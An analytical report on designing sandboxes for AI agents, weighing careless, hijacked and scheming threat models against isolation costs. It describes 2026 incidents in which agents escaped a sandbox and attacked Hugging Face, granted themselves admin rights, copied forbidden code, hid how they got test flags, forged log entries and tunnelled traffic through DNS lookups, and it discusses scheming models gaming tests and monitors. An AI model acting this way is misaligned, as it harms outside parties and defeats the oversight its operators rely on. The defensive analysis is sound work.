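When failures are random, test results give a simple upper bound on their rate. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and after 10,000, that it is below 0.03%.

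The calculation works reasonably well for a careless agent if the test tasks resemble real ones. But it fails if the model behaves differently when tested. If a scheming model recognises a test and behaves well, the result is not evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, however many times the testers repeat the test. The table shows what 1,000 clean runs would establish if the model always behaved well in tests it recognised and acted normally in the others.

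| Tests the model recognises | Runs that count as evidence | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | No useful bound |

In practice, nobody knows which row applies. Even if the model doesn't recognise a test, the test may lack the opportunity the model is waiting for. If that opportunity arises in one session in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 ordinary test sessions. Testers can stage it, but an unusually tempting situation may look more like a test.

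Better statistics solve only part of the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that bounds the chance of a kind of failure testers haven't yet seen and can correct for known differences between test tasks and real ones. But a scheming model may respond differently to the same task depending on whether it expects to be watched, and testers don't know how large that difference is.

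Adding more kinds of tests may not help much either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. If all the evidence reflects that strategy, any combination of tests can reveal only so much about the model's safety, because ten different test suites might all record the same good behaviour. The paper also proves that a clean result can't be informative when the harm is rare enough relative to the size of the test. For example, a model that does harm once in 100,000 runs has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 runs without doing any.

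Applying the 3/n rule also requires knowing what a developer's reported zero refers to. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several zero or near-zero results. The OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counts tasks that the model could attempt 30 times, so neither number can simply be used as n in the formula.

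The same doubt applies when a company uses its models to test the sandbox. OpenAI is investing in models that continuously attack the company's own boundaries, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. These attacks should find many ordinary weaknesses, but a scheming model could find one and not report it. The company therefore also needs tests by people, or by models that are unlikely to share the scheming model's goals.

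### What tests of inclination have found

Tests of whether models are inclined to scheme have had mixed results. In May 2025, Apollo Research found more strategic deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 than in any other model it had studied. It has since reported low rates of covert deception and sabotage in GPT-5.4, and in July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. But Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model before it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

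*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 400 scenarios and found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor it varied. In several models, scheming also increased when the agent was told that overseers would monitor only its actions. The study kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, and it tested older models such as o1, so its rates don't show how often current agents scheme in ordinary work.

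Researchers disagree about what such tests show. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that many studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions and describe models in unjustifiably human terms. A model told to achieve its goal at all costs may just be following instructions. Defenders quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reply that extreme scenarios are meant to reveal what a model might do, and that the criticisms don't apply to every study. Summerfield and colleagues accept the second point and still consider the risk serious enough to deserve better research.

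The critics are right that designers can't get a rate of scheming from these tests. The tests can reveal conditions that make scheming more likely, such as a strong long-term goal, and designers can avoid some of those conditions. But tests miss problems that appear in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a long-running model that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

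### Requirements under the three threat models

Each column in the table adds to the requirements in the columns to its left.

| | Careless agent | Hijacked agent | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Allow writes only in the workspace; keep snapshots and backups out of reach | Hide secrets; block changes to hooks, settings and start-up files | Treat every file the agent writes as hostile; start with empty memory except for notes a person has checked |
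| Network | Separate staging from production | Allow only listed destinations, and limit the accounts and functions the agent can use there | Enforce the limits from outside the sandbox; restrict and record messages between agents |
| Credentials | Issue narrow, short-lived keys | Keep keys outside the sandbox and let a proxy add them | Give each session its own revocable identity; add up the access of all copies |
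| Approvals | Use a classifier for routine actions and a person for irreversible ones | Keep hostile text away from the approver; require a new approval for each exception | Use an approver that doesn't share the model's training; let nothing inside the sandbox grant exceptions |
| Isolation | Use operating-system limits that also cover child processes | Sandbox the whole development environment, preferably in a virtual machine | Require a virtual machine with a second barrier; isolate programs that process the agent's output |
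| Logs | Record enough to find and undo mistakes | Record what the agent read and where it sent data | Send logs out of the sandbox as the agent works, and monitor them live |
| Treatment of output | Test and review it as usual | Look for planted flaws if the agent read untrusted text | Review all of it as a stranger's work; run it with the least access it needs |

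## Does the agent's motive matter once it is capable enough?

Motive matters less for the outer limits of a sandbox as agents become more capable, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task can break into the same systems as an attacker. In July 2026, for example, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. Motive still matters for the other safeguards, because it affects whether an agent accepts a refusal, what it hides, whether better instructions help and how far people can trust its work.

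### How a blocked task leads an agent out of bounds

Anthropic has observed that better models err less but find more unexpected paths to a goal. Pressure to finish the task probably explains much of this. As models get better at ordinary tasks, a larger share of their failures comes from tasks that are very hard, or impossible with the access the agent has. Once a persistent agent has tried every permitted route, only unapproved ones are left. A weak agent tries these and fails, perhaps without the user ever noticing, but a capable agent may succeed.

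Wider access increases the damage such a success can do. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to grant that much access.

An agent may resort to hacking even when its task has nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May 2026, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online. Its sandbox blocked the internet, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get online by attacking a service it had permission to use. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

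Training can reward this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a website whose interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the training process counted the task as a success. If training checks only the result, it also rewards the method the agent used to get it. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

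The deployment repair agent could face the same pressure. If the fault lies in the cloud provider's software, no action the developer has permitted will fix it, and an agent trained to get deployments working may keep looking for one that will.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the full ability of two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained for persistence and teamwork. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

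The sandbox gave the agents no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. From 8 July, agents got out through a service they had permission to use. They also found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

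Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

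OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers made up at most a few percent of them. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of those joined in. Testing the agents one at a time could have missed most of this risk, because most attackers joined only after another agent had found a way in.

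### What the agents were after

An early account in Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. The transcripts that METR later examined don't support that suggestion. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only its assigned server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the job.

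OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already worked out which flags the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face's files would show them how to fool it. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

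METR had an AI model sort the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
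| Reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Help the other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough because METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for its analysis. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read, which may make their reasoning look better than it was.

Task pressure explains only part of what the agents did. Some ran experiments that would likely make them fail their own tasks but give the others useful information. An agent pursuing only its own score wouldn't do that. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and METR notes that agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. In that respect, the board worked much like prompt injection, since text the agents read changed what they did, although no outside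 attacker had planted it.

The incident therefore doesn't neatly fit any one of the three threat models. The goal grew out of the assigned task, but messages from other agents steered many participants, and some tried to deceive the system that graded them. An overeager agent is still the closest match, because METR describes no goal beyond passing the tests and helping the other agents. But a designer who expected only honest overreach would probably not have planned for 700 agents working together.

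### Tests that could reach real systems from the start

OpenAI's agents had to break out, but in two other cases that came to light within weeks, no working barrier separated the agents from real systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that misconfigured tests had exposed real systems to its models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the UK institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do.

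AISI ran its evaluation 122 times with seven models. Across 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

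Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. Models varied widely around this average, with one taking nearly all the actions. The 8% figure also isn't comparable with the share of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents first had to find a way out.

According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, the agents' attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm. In the most serious sequence, an agent directed sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour at a real software maintainer, though nobody had specifically told it to. The maintainer rejected its code. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the unusual activity on 28 July, but the activity had started on 25 July. Harm seems to have depended less on the agents' motives than on whether their attempts worked.

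### Should the boundary depend on motive?

Prasakis, who built the SideKernel sandbox for coding agents on Macs, argues that the agent's motive shouldn't matter. Prasakis designed SideKernel on the assumption that the agent has full control of everything inside the sandbox, and calls it "immaterial" whether planted text turned the agent hostile or the agent made a dangerous error by itself. The boundary has to stop the same actions in both cases.

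Motive is also hard to determine in practice, which is a reason to ignore it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and could still only estimate the agents' motives. An operating system has to allow or refuse a connection in a fraction of a second, based only on the destination and the data.

Multikernel, a systems software company, argues instead that prompt injection and plain error both call for fine-grained policy rather than stronger isolation. Such a policy sets detailed rules for what the agent may do with each file, service and key. The argument is persuasive because careless and hijacked agents often do harm with access that someone gave them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token, and a stronger virtual machine would have let the request through.

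Neither argument requires the designer to work out the agent's motive. They differ over what to strengthen, and the incidents partly support both.

AISI's case favours Multikernel. The agents had an open internet connection, so a stronger virtual machine would have changed nothing, while a short list of permitted destinations could have blocked the actions. Anthropic's misconfigured tests support Multikernel less clearly. Better rules would help only if people configured them correctly, and detailed rules create more chances for mistakes.

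The attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness in relying on policy alone. OpenAI had restricted what agents could do with the permitted service, and the agents got past the restrictions. The program that enforces a policy may stop an ordinary error or a moderately capable hijacked agent but fail against a more capable agent. For such agents, the designer needs a second barrier outside the program.

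Stronger isolation of the agent's machine wouldn't have been enough either, because OpenAI had deliberately left the service within the agents' reach. Prasakis separates the boundary that protects the host computer from the one that protects the user's data and outside parties. A micro-VM mainly strengthens the first, but Hugging Face needed the second. He acknowledges that SideKernel doesn't cover the two equally, and cites OpenAI's incident to show how hard it is to sandbox powerful agents. After the incident, OpenAI strengthened both boundaries by requiring micro-VMs for these research workloads, initially blocking all their outbound connections and eventually removing the service. It also halted work on the research model.

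Anthropic's experience suggests that policy is likely to fail in custom code. The widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, while the proxy Anthropic wrote to enforce an allowlist let files out. Other companies have tested general-purpose isolation for years, but fine-grained rules often depend on new code written for one product. Multikernel is probably right that most designers should first narrow what the agent can do with its access. As agents become more capable, though, designers also have to assume that some of the programs enforcing those limits will fail.

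### Where motive still matters

An agent that tries to break out under pressure to complete a task may stop if someone removes the pressure. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or accepting "this can't be done" as a good answer, should prevent many attempts to break out. The repair developer can tell her agent to stop and report when the permitted routes fail. But a scheming model could make the same report and still pursue its own goal.

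Some of the agents accepted limits. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset but asked the others first. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. A third recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Such cases were rare, and METR found that ethical concerns seldom changed what the agents did.

An automated reviewer could have refused many more actions. OpenAI ran Codex's Auto-review on a sample of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. That test doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, and these agents were unusually good at finding workarounds.

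Motive also affects how much people can learn from the logs. METR found that the agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and wrote openly about their plans. This supports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A scheming model that knew about the monitoring might keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

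Deception aimed at a machine can still corrupt records that people need. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all those it noticed were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may cover different records, but the discrepancy is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't change them. People also shouldn't count on one agent to report another. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted anyone.

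Clearer instructions help most when the agent tries to follow them. AISI hadn't explicitly told its agents what they must not do on the internet, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so better instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using its production harness and standing instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI changed both together, so the experiments don't show how much the instructions contributed.

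Running many agents limits the benefit, as it does with prompt injection. Even a very low rate of misbehavior can leave a few offenders among tens of thousands of agents, and at Hugging Face one agent's discovery was enough for hundreds of others to follow.

Instructions can also backfire. ExploitGym's instructions already made clear that agents would fail unless they used the specified weakness, and many agents responded by looking for ways to hide how they had obtained their flags. If the only penalty for breaking a rule is a failing grade, an agent trying to pass has a reason to conceal violations.

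Even an agent with no hostile aim can produce misleading work if it cares mainly about passing. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. The copy was correct, but it didn't show whether the agent could write such a library. The repair agent could also make a failing check pass without fixing the fault. Tests that the agent hasn't seen should expose such shortcuts, but a scheming model would put its flaws where no test would detect them.

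After an incident, knowing the motive helps a company decide what to fix. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the permitted service. It rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. The repair had closed one way out but left the impossible tasks and the persistent model in place.

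The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to investigate the motives behind their most serious incidents and how those motives arose. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover how the behaviour developed in training, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of that.

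## What does designing for the worst case cost?

Designing for a scheming model adds some computing time, but its much larger drawbacks are the human time it takes and the work it leaves unfinished. Strong isolation, set up well, makes a task take perhaps 10% longer. Cutting off the network stops the agent from doing part of its job, and carefully reviewing everything it produces can use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Whether these precautions are worthwhile depends on how likely a scheming model is to cause serious harm, which nobody knows. In the invented example at the end of this section, the strictest design is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 3% a year.

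### Cheap controls and expensive ones

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox gives a lot of protection and costs little. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose proxy adds a key only to requests to the service the key belongs to. The agent can use the service as before, so the developer loses almost nothing once the proxy is running.

Disposable workspaces also add little overhead. In Tracekit Box, the agent works on a copy of the project without the credential files. Anything it writes outside the workspace disappears when the job ends, and its changes come back as a patch that the host checks file by file. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that can save and restore an agent's files and running programs within milliseconds. Its test runs averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores each, so an agent could go back after almost every mistake without much delay.

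These two controls help whatever the agent's motive, so a designer who worries only about careless errors also has good reason to use them. They take more work if a company builds them itself. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, and Ghosh found and fixed nine faults by feeding it malformed input. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy suggests that a sandbox is most likely to fail in new code of this kind, so adopting a well-tested tool is usually better.

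Removing the network prevents an agent from doing much of its ordinary work. Without a connection, the agent repairing the failing deployment couldn't install a package, read the documentation or deploy to staging, and the developer would have to do all of that for it. Less drastic limits keep most of the benefit. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek sets network access task by task. A task may have access to the main registry of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript, and its permissions can change between stages. In Ghosh's design, a connection to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it, which only works if someone is there to respond.

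Human review of all output is probably the most expensive control, because its cost grows with the amount of work the agent does, while a proxy costs about the same whether the agent makes two changes or 200. If an agent proposes 20 changes a day and a reviewer needs half an hour to check each one as carefully as a stranger's work, review takes ten hours a day, which is more than one full-time job.

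The cost of duplicated infrastructure falls between these extremes. The repair agent's company would need a separate build server without production keys, log storage that the agent can't edit, and an approval model from another provider. A large company can afford each of these, but someone has to maintain them all.

### What isolation costs in time and memory

The main forms of isolation differ in how much they share with the host computer. A process sandbox uses the operating system's rules to restrict a program. A container also gives the program its own view of files and networks, but uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. gVisor, a Google product, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. A micro-VM has its own kernel.

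In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) compared their process sandbox with Docker containers on a Linux workstation. They also list start-up times for gVisor and the Firecracker micro-VM, but don't report measuring them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives approximate figures for gVisor's runtime overhead, from agents deployed in healthcare.

| Isolation | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | About 5 milliseconds added | No measurable slowdown of a database server |
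| Container (Docker) | About a quarter of a second | The same database server ran at about 76% of its normal speed |
| gVisor | About 200 milliseconds (listed, not measured) | 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection; 20% to 40% on sequential file reads |
| Micro-VM (Firecracker) | About 100 milliseconds (listed, not measured) | About a quarter as many per server as containers in DeepSeek's production system |

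Start-up time matters mostly when every command gets a new sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend about eight seconds of it starting Docker containers, but less than a fifth of a second starting Sandlock. If one sandbox lasts for the whole job, the delay occurs only once. DeepSeek's micro-VMs typically run for about 15 minutes, so a start-up delay of a tenth of a second is negligible. Even gVisor's delays are small compared with the half-second to three seconds that *Caging the Agents* allows for each reply from a language model.

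Preparing the software inside a sandbox can take much longer than creating the boundary around it. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 programming tasks in containers and found that starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time. Most tasks lasted several minutes, so this delay was far longer than Docker's quarter-second start-up time. Most of the delay came from the container software changing the ownership of files in system images that averaged 3.5 gigabytes. A better set-up could avoid much of this work without weakening the isolation.

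Two other projects try to reduce the same delay. *Readie* (2026) starts sandboxes from saved memory with the common software libraries already loaded. DeepSeek fetches only the parts of an image that a task uses. In a test with 8,192 containers, DeepSeek's method finished all the tasks in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when each server downloaded the full images first.

Memory is the larger cost for a company that runs many agents. Zheng and colleagues found that a coding agent needs about 185 megabytes when idle but can jump to 2–4 gigabytes for a second or two while it runs tests. Reserving the peak for every agent wastes most of a server's memory, but the server may run out if it reserves less. Micro-VMs make this harder because each tends to keep memory it has finished using. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that one simple way of running Firecracker agents on a server short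 of memory succeeded in only 20% to 70% of attempts. Reclaiming memory from agents while they waited for the language model avoided the failures.

DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 micro-VMs on one server. Huang and colleagues present these as loads the system has handled, not as a controlled comparison, and the jobs probably differed. Some of the gap is also avoidable, since letting micro-VMs share one copy of common files cut their peak memory use by 40.2%, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

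DeepSeek's containers also run inside larger virtual machines, so an agent that escapes its container still doesn't reach the server. This resembles the container within a virtual machine that Marchand and colleagues recommend, and it has much less overhead than giving each agent its own virtual machine. But an escaped agent could reach the other containers in the same virtual machine.

A shared kernel is also a drawback when agents aren't hostile. One of DeepSeek's agents searched every file on the system with an ordinary command, hit a bug and crashed the kernel. Every container using that kernel would have stopped too. On a shared server, the protection micro-VMs give against such crashes can offset part of their overhead, even if the agents are only careless.

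Wang works for Multikernel, the company behind Sandlock, so he has an interest in showing that light isolation is enough. But he and Zheng recommend a micro-VM when hostile users share a machine, and they say Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks on the kernel. Its speed is therefore no reason to use it against a scheming model, which might look for a kernel flaw to exploit.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured the slowdown from a sandbox closer to what a designer who fears scheming would want. They ran the agent in one virtual machine and the software that enforces its limits in another. Hardware separates the two even if the agent takes over its own kernel. Over 12 tasks, each repeated six times, the average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, or 7% longer. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model, which the extra machine doesn't slow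 down. Local work alone took 33% longer, and large transfers between programs ran at less than half their usual speed. Adding a tamper-proof log raised the average to 95.0 seconds, 11% above the original.

The 7% figure is rough. Tasks that relied mainly on the disk ran 4% faster with the second machine, presumably because the agent took fewer steps. The baseline agent already ran inside a protected virtual machine, so the figure excludes the overhead of moving it there from a laptop. The second machine also took a third of the available processors and memory. Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board and expect lower overheads on production hardware.

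### The trouble with Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic built Claude Cowork around a virtual machine because its users are mostly office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command before approving it. A fixed boundary means they don't have to make that decision. But in the first version, if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out what had gone wrong.

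Because the agent's main loop now runs on the host, Claude can still respond when the virtual machine crashes. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. That seems reasonable if the threat is careless error. If the model is the adversary, the designer also has to check the loop, because it handles the model's output outside the virtual machine.

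Anthropic also moved local connectors, the small programs that link Claude to other software, out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit there and tended to break when the machine was updated. Some couldn't work there at all because they had to connect to a database or another program on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which connectors to allow, as they would for any other software.

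The virtual machine also caused trouble with corporate security teams. Many companies install monitoring software on every employee's computer, and some have to show auditors that it covers everything. That software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic advises other developers to set aside time early to discuss the problem with customers. A company may therefore have to choose between containing an agent well and monitoring it live, or pay for a second monitoring system inside the virtual machine.

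### Friction in both directions

A sandbox can also save work. Claude Code's process sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within the boundary can run without approval. Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the paid testers described earlier caught more of the dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts.

Designing for the worst case adds configuration work. Anthropic points out in its account of auto mode that each new capability needs configuring. If the repair agent has to use a new package registry, someone must add it to the allowlist and work out what else the agent could do there. A design that allows no exceptions avoids this work but leaves the agent unable to use the registry. Agents also complete fewer tasks under designs that separate instructions from data, such as CaMeL.

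Inconvenience seems to drive people away from sandboxes more than slowness does. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents; 26 were using a sandbox and seven had given one up. Among those 33, eight had struggled with network connections, eight with setting up their tools and logins again, and only four complained that the sandbox was slow. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security wasn't worth the effort. The survey was small and informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so most developers may be less patient.

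Some of the inconvenience comes from compatibility. Wang and Zheng ran common programming tools unmodified under Sandlock after giving each one access to its temporary folders. Micro-VMs on a Mac cause more trouble. Those for coding agents usually run Linux, so they can't test a native Mac application. None of the five that Prasakis got working notified programs inside the sandbox when a file changed outside it, so a tool that reloads the project after every edit may miss the developer's changes.

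Making a sandbox easier to use can weaken it. SideKernel, Prasakis's micro-VM, automatically shares the current folder and makes any network service the agent starts available on the host, so developers don't have to configure either. But the agent can destroy anything in the folder, and a hostile agent could offer the host a malicious service. Prasakis accepts those risks on the view that a safer sandbox doesn't protect anyone if developers won't run it.

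An overly strict sandbox can also leave users unprotected, because they may switch it off. A developer whose build fails can spend an hour finding the folder or address that the sandbox blocks, or she can switch the sandbox off in a few seconds. That gives her access to the folder she needed, but it also removes protection from her credential file and the rest of her computer. Some users in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied switched theirs off. A company can prevent this with settings users can't override, but then it needs someone who can approve a reasonable exception within minutes.

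### What the labs paid after the 2026 incidents

For the AI companies, the burden has mainly been delayed work and reassigned staff. OpenAI paused training and put off research after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Ghosh notes that OpenAI reported a further incident in September, in which a research agent had reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in domain-name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover.

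At an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year, which is not Anthropic's figure, 150 engineers cost about $75 million a year. Not all of that is a loss, since they are presumably improving products that customers use, but they aren't doing the work Anthropic had planned for them. The cost of a training pause is harder to estimate because it depends on what the company would have earned or learned in the meantime.

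OpenAI incurred part of these costs because it had designed for too weak a threat. Stronger isolation before July would also have taken OpenAI time, but it could have chosen when to do the work. These costs also exclude those of Hugging Face, which had to lock out the agents and investigate what they had taken.

### An invented example

The choice between a moderate and a strict design depends on a short calculation. The figures here are invented for a medium-sized company that runs coding agents every day.

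Design B, which has egress control and keeps secrets out of the sandbox, costs $90,000 a year. Running the proxy and maintaining the allowlist costs $50,000, and expected losses from the careless errors and hijackings that still get through add $40,000. Design C, which puts each agent in a micro-VM with no network and has people review everything it produces, costs $409,000 a year. Reviewers account for $300,000 of that, extra machines for $60,000, work the agent can't do without a network for $40,000, and remaining losses from careless errors and hijackings for $9,000.

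Now suppose that an attempt by a scheming model would cost the company $20 million if nothing stopped it. B lets through 70% of that loss on average, and C lets through 20%. If p is the chance of such an attempt in a year, the expected annual costs are:

- B: $90,000 + p × 70% × $20 million
- C: $409,000 + p × 20% × $20 million

Design C costs $319,000 more to run but prevents another $10 million of loss whenever an attempt occurs. The two designs have the same expected cost when p, the probability of an attempt, is $319,000 divided by $10 million, or about 3.2%.

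| Chance of a scheming attempt in a year | Expected cost of B | Expected cost of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $104,000 | $413,000 |
| 1% | $230,000 | $449,000 |
| 3.2% | $538,000 | $537,000 |
| 10% | $1,490,000 | $809,000 |

If the loss were ten times larger, at $200 million, C would be worth its cost at any probability above about 0.32%. A loss could grow that much if many copies of the model acted on the same day.

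The company could also keep B and review only the changes that affect logins, permissions or deployment settings. Suppose this costs another $60,000 a year and reduces the share of loss that gets through from 70% to 50%. That step pays once the yearly chance exceeds 1.5%. Going from there to C would cost a further $259,000 and pays only above about 4.3%. The overall threshold of 3.2% combines the two steps, so it doesn't show that the first is fairly good value and the second is poor.

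The threshold also assumes that developers use C. If they did a quarter of their work with no sandbox because C was too restrictive, and nothing stopped an attempt there, C would let through 40% of the expected loss instead of 20%, and the threshold would rise to 5.3%. The loss could be greater still, since a scheming model would prefer to act in the unprotected sessions.

### What the calculation leaves out

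The probability is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI's clean monitoring record gives only upper limits, which depend on how well the monitor detects scheming. For a company that runs 100,000 sessions a year, the limits calculated earlier correspond to a yearly chance of at most 1.5% if the monitor caught every case, or at most 78% if it caught one case in a hundred. Design B is cheaper at 1.5%, and design C is cheaper at 78%. The true chance may be close to zero, but the company can't tell from the clean record which design to buy.

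The shares of 70% and 20% are just as uncertain. Nobody can measure how many flaws a reviewer would miss if a capable model had chosen them to escape notice. If C let through 50% of the loss instead of 20%, the threshold would rise to about 8%.

The calculation also includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a scheming attempt costs the company $20 million and its customers and other outsiders $180 million. The company would still choose B if the chance of an attempt is below 3.2%, although C is worth its cost above 0.32% when everyone's losses are counted. Hugging Face was such an outsider, because it bore the effects of a sandbox that another company had designed. Contracts, insurance or liability law can make the company pay for more of the harm it causes, but not if the damage exceeds what it owns.

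Judged by average loss, a 1% chance of losing $20 million is equal to a certain loss of $200,000. But a company with $5 million in the bank could survive losing $200,000 and not $20 million. Some harms, such as the publication of patients' medical records, also have no adequate price. A company can relax strict controls if they prove unnecessary, but it can't take back leaked records. Companies therefore have reason to spend more than the average loss suggests on controls for agents that could do something irreversible, but not for every agent they run.

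## How do practitioners choose among the three?

Most vendors design for careless and hijacked agents together, and few say that their products would contain a scheming model. They rarely justify the choice by estimating how often each failure happens. They seem to base it more on who will supervise the agent, what it can reach and who would bear the consequences of a mistake. Many users then loosen the controls, so an agent may run with much less protection than the vendor intended.

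### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic isolates its three main agent products in different ways. Claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. The agent can't access the user's computer, so it can do her little harm, but it also couldn't repair her deployment. The danger is mainly to Anthropic's own systems and its other customers, so most of the work before launch was ordinary security engineering, such as configuring the network and authenticating internal services.

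Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At launch, Anthropic let it read files freely but required approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. The company reasoned that developers can read a command and already install packages written by strangers several times a week. Approval fatigue set in within weeks, and Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox.

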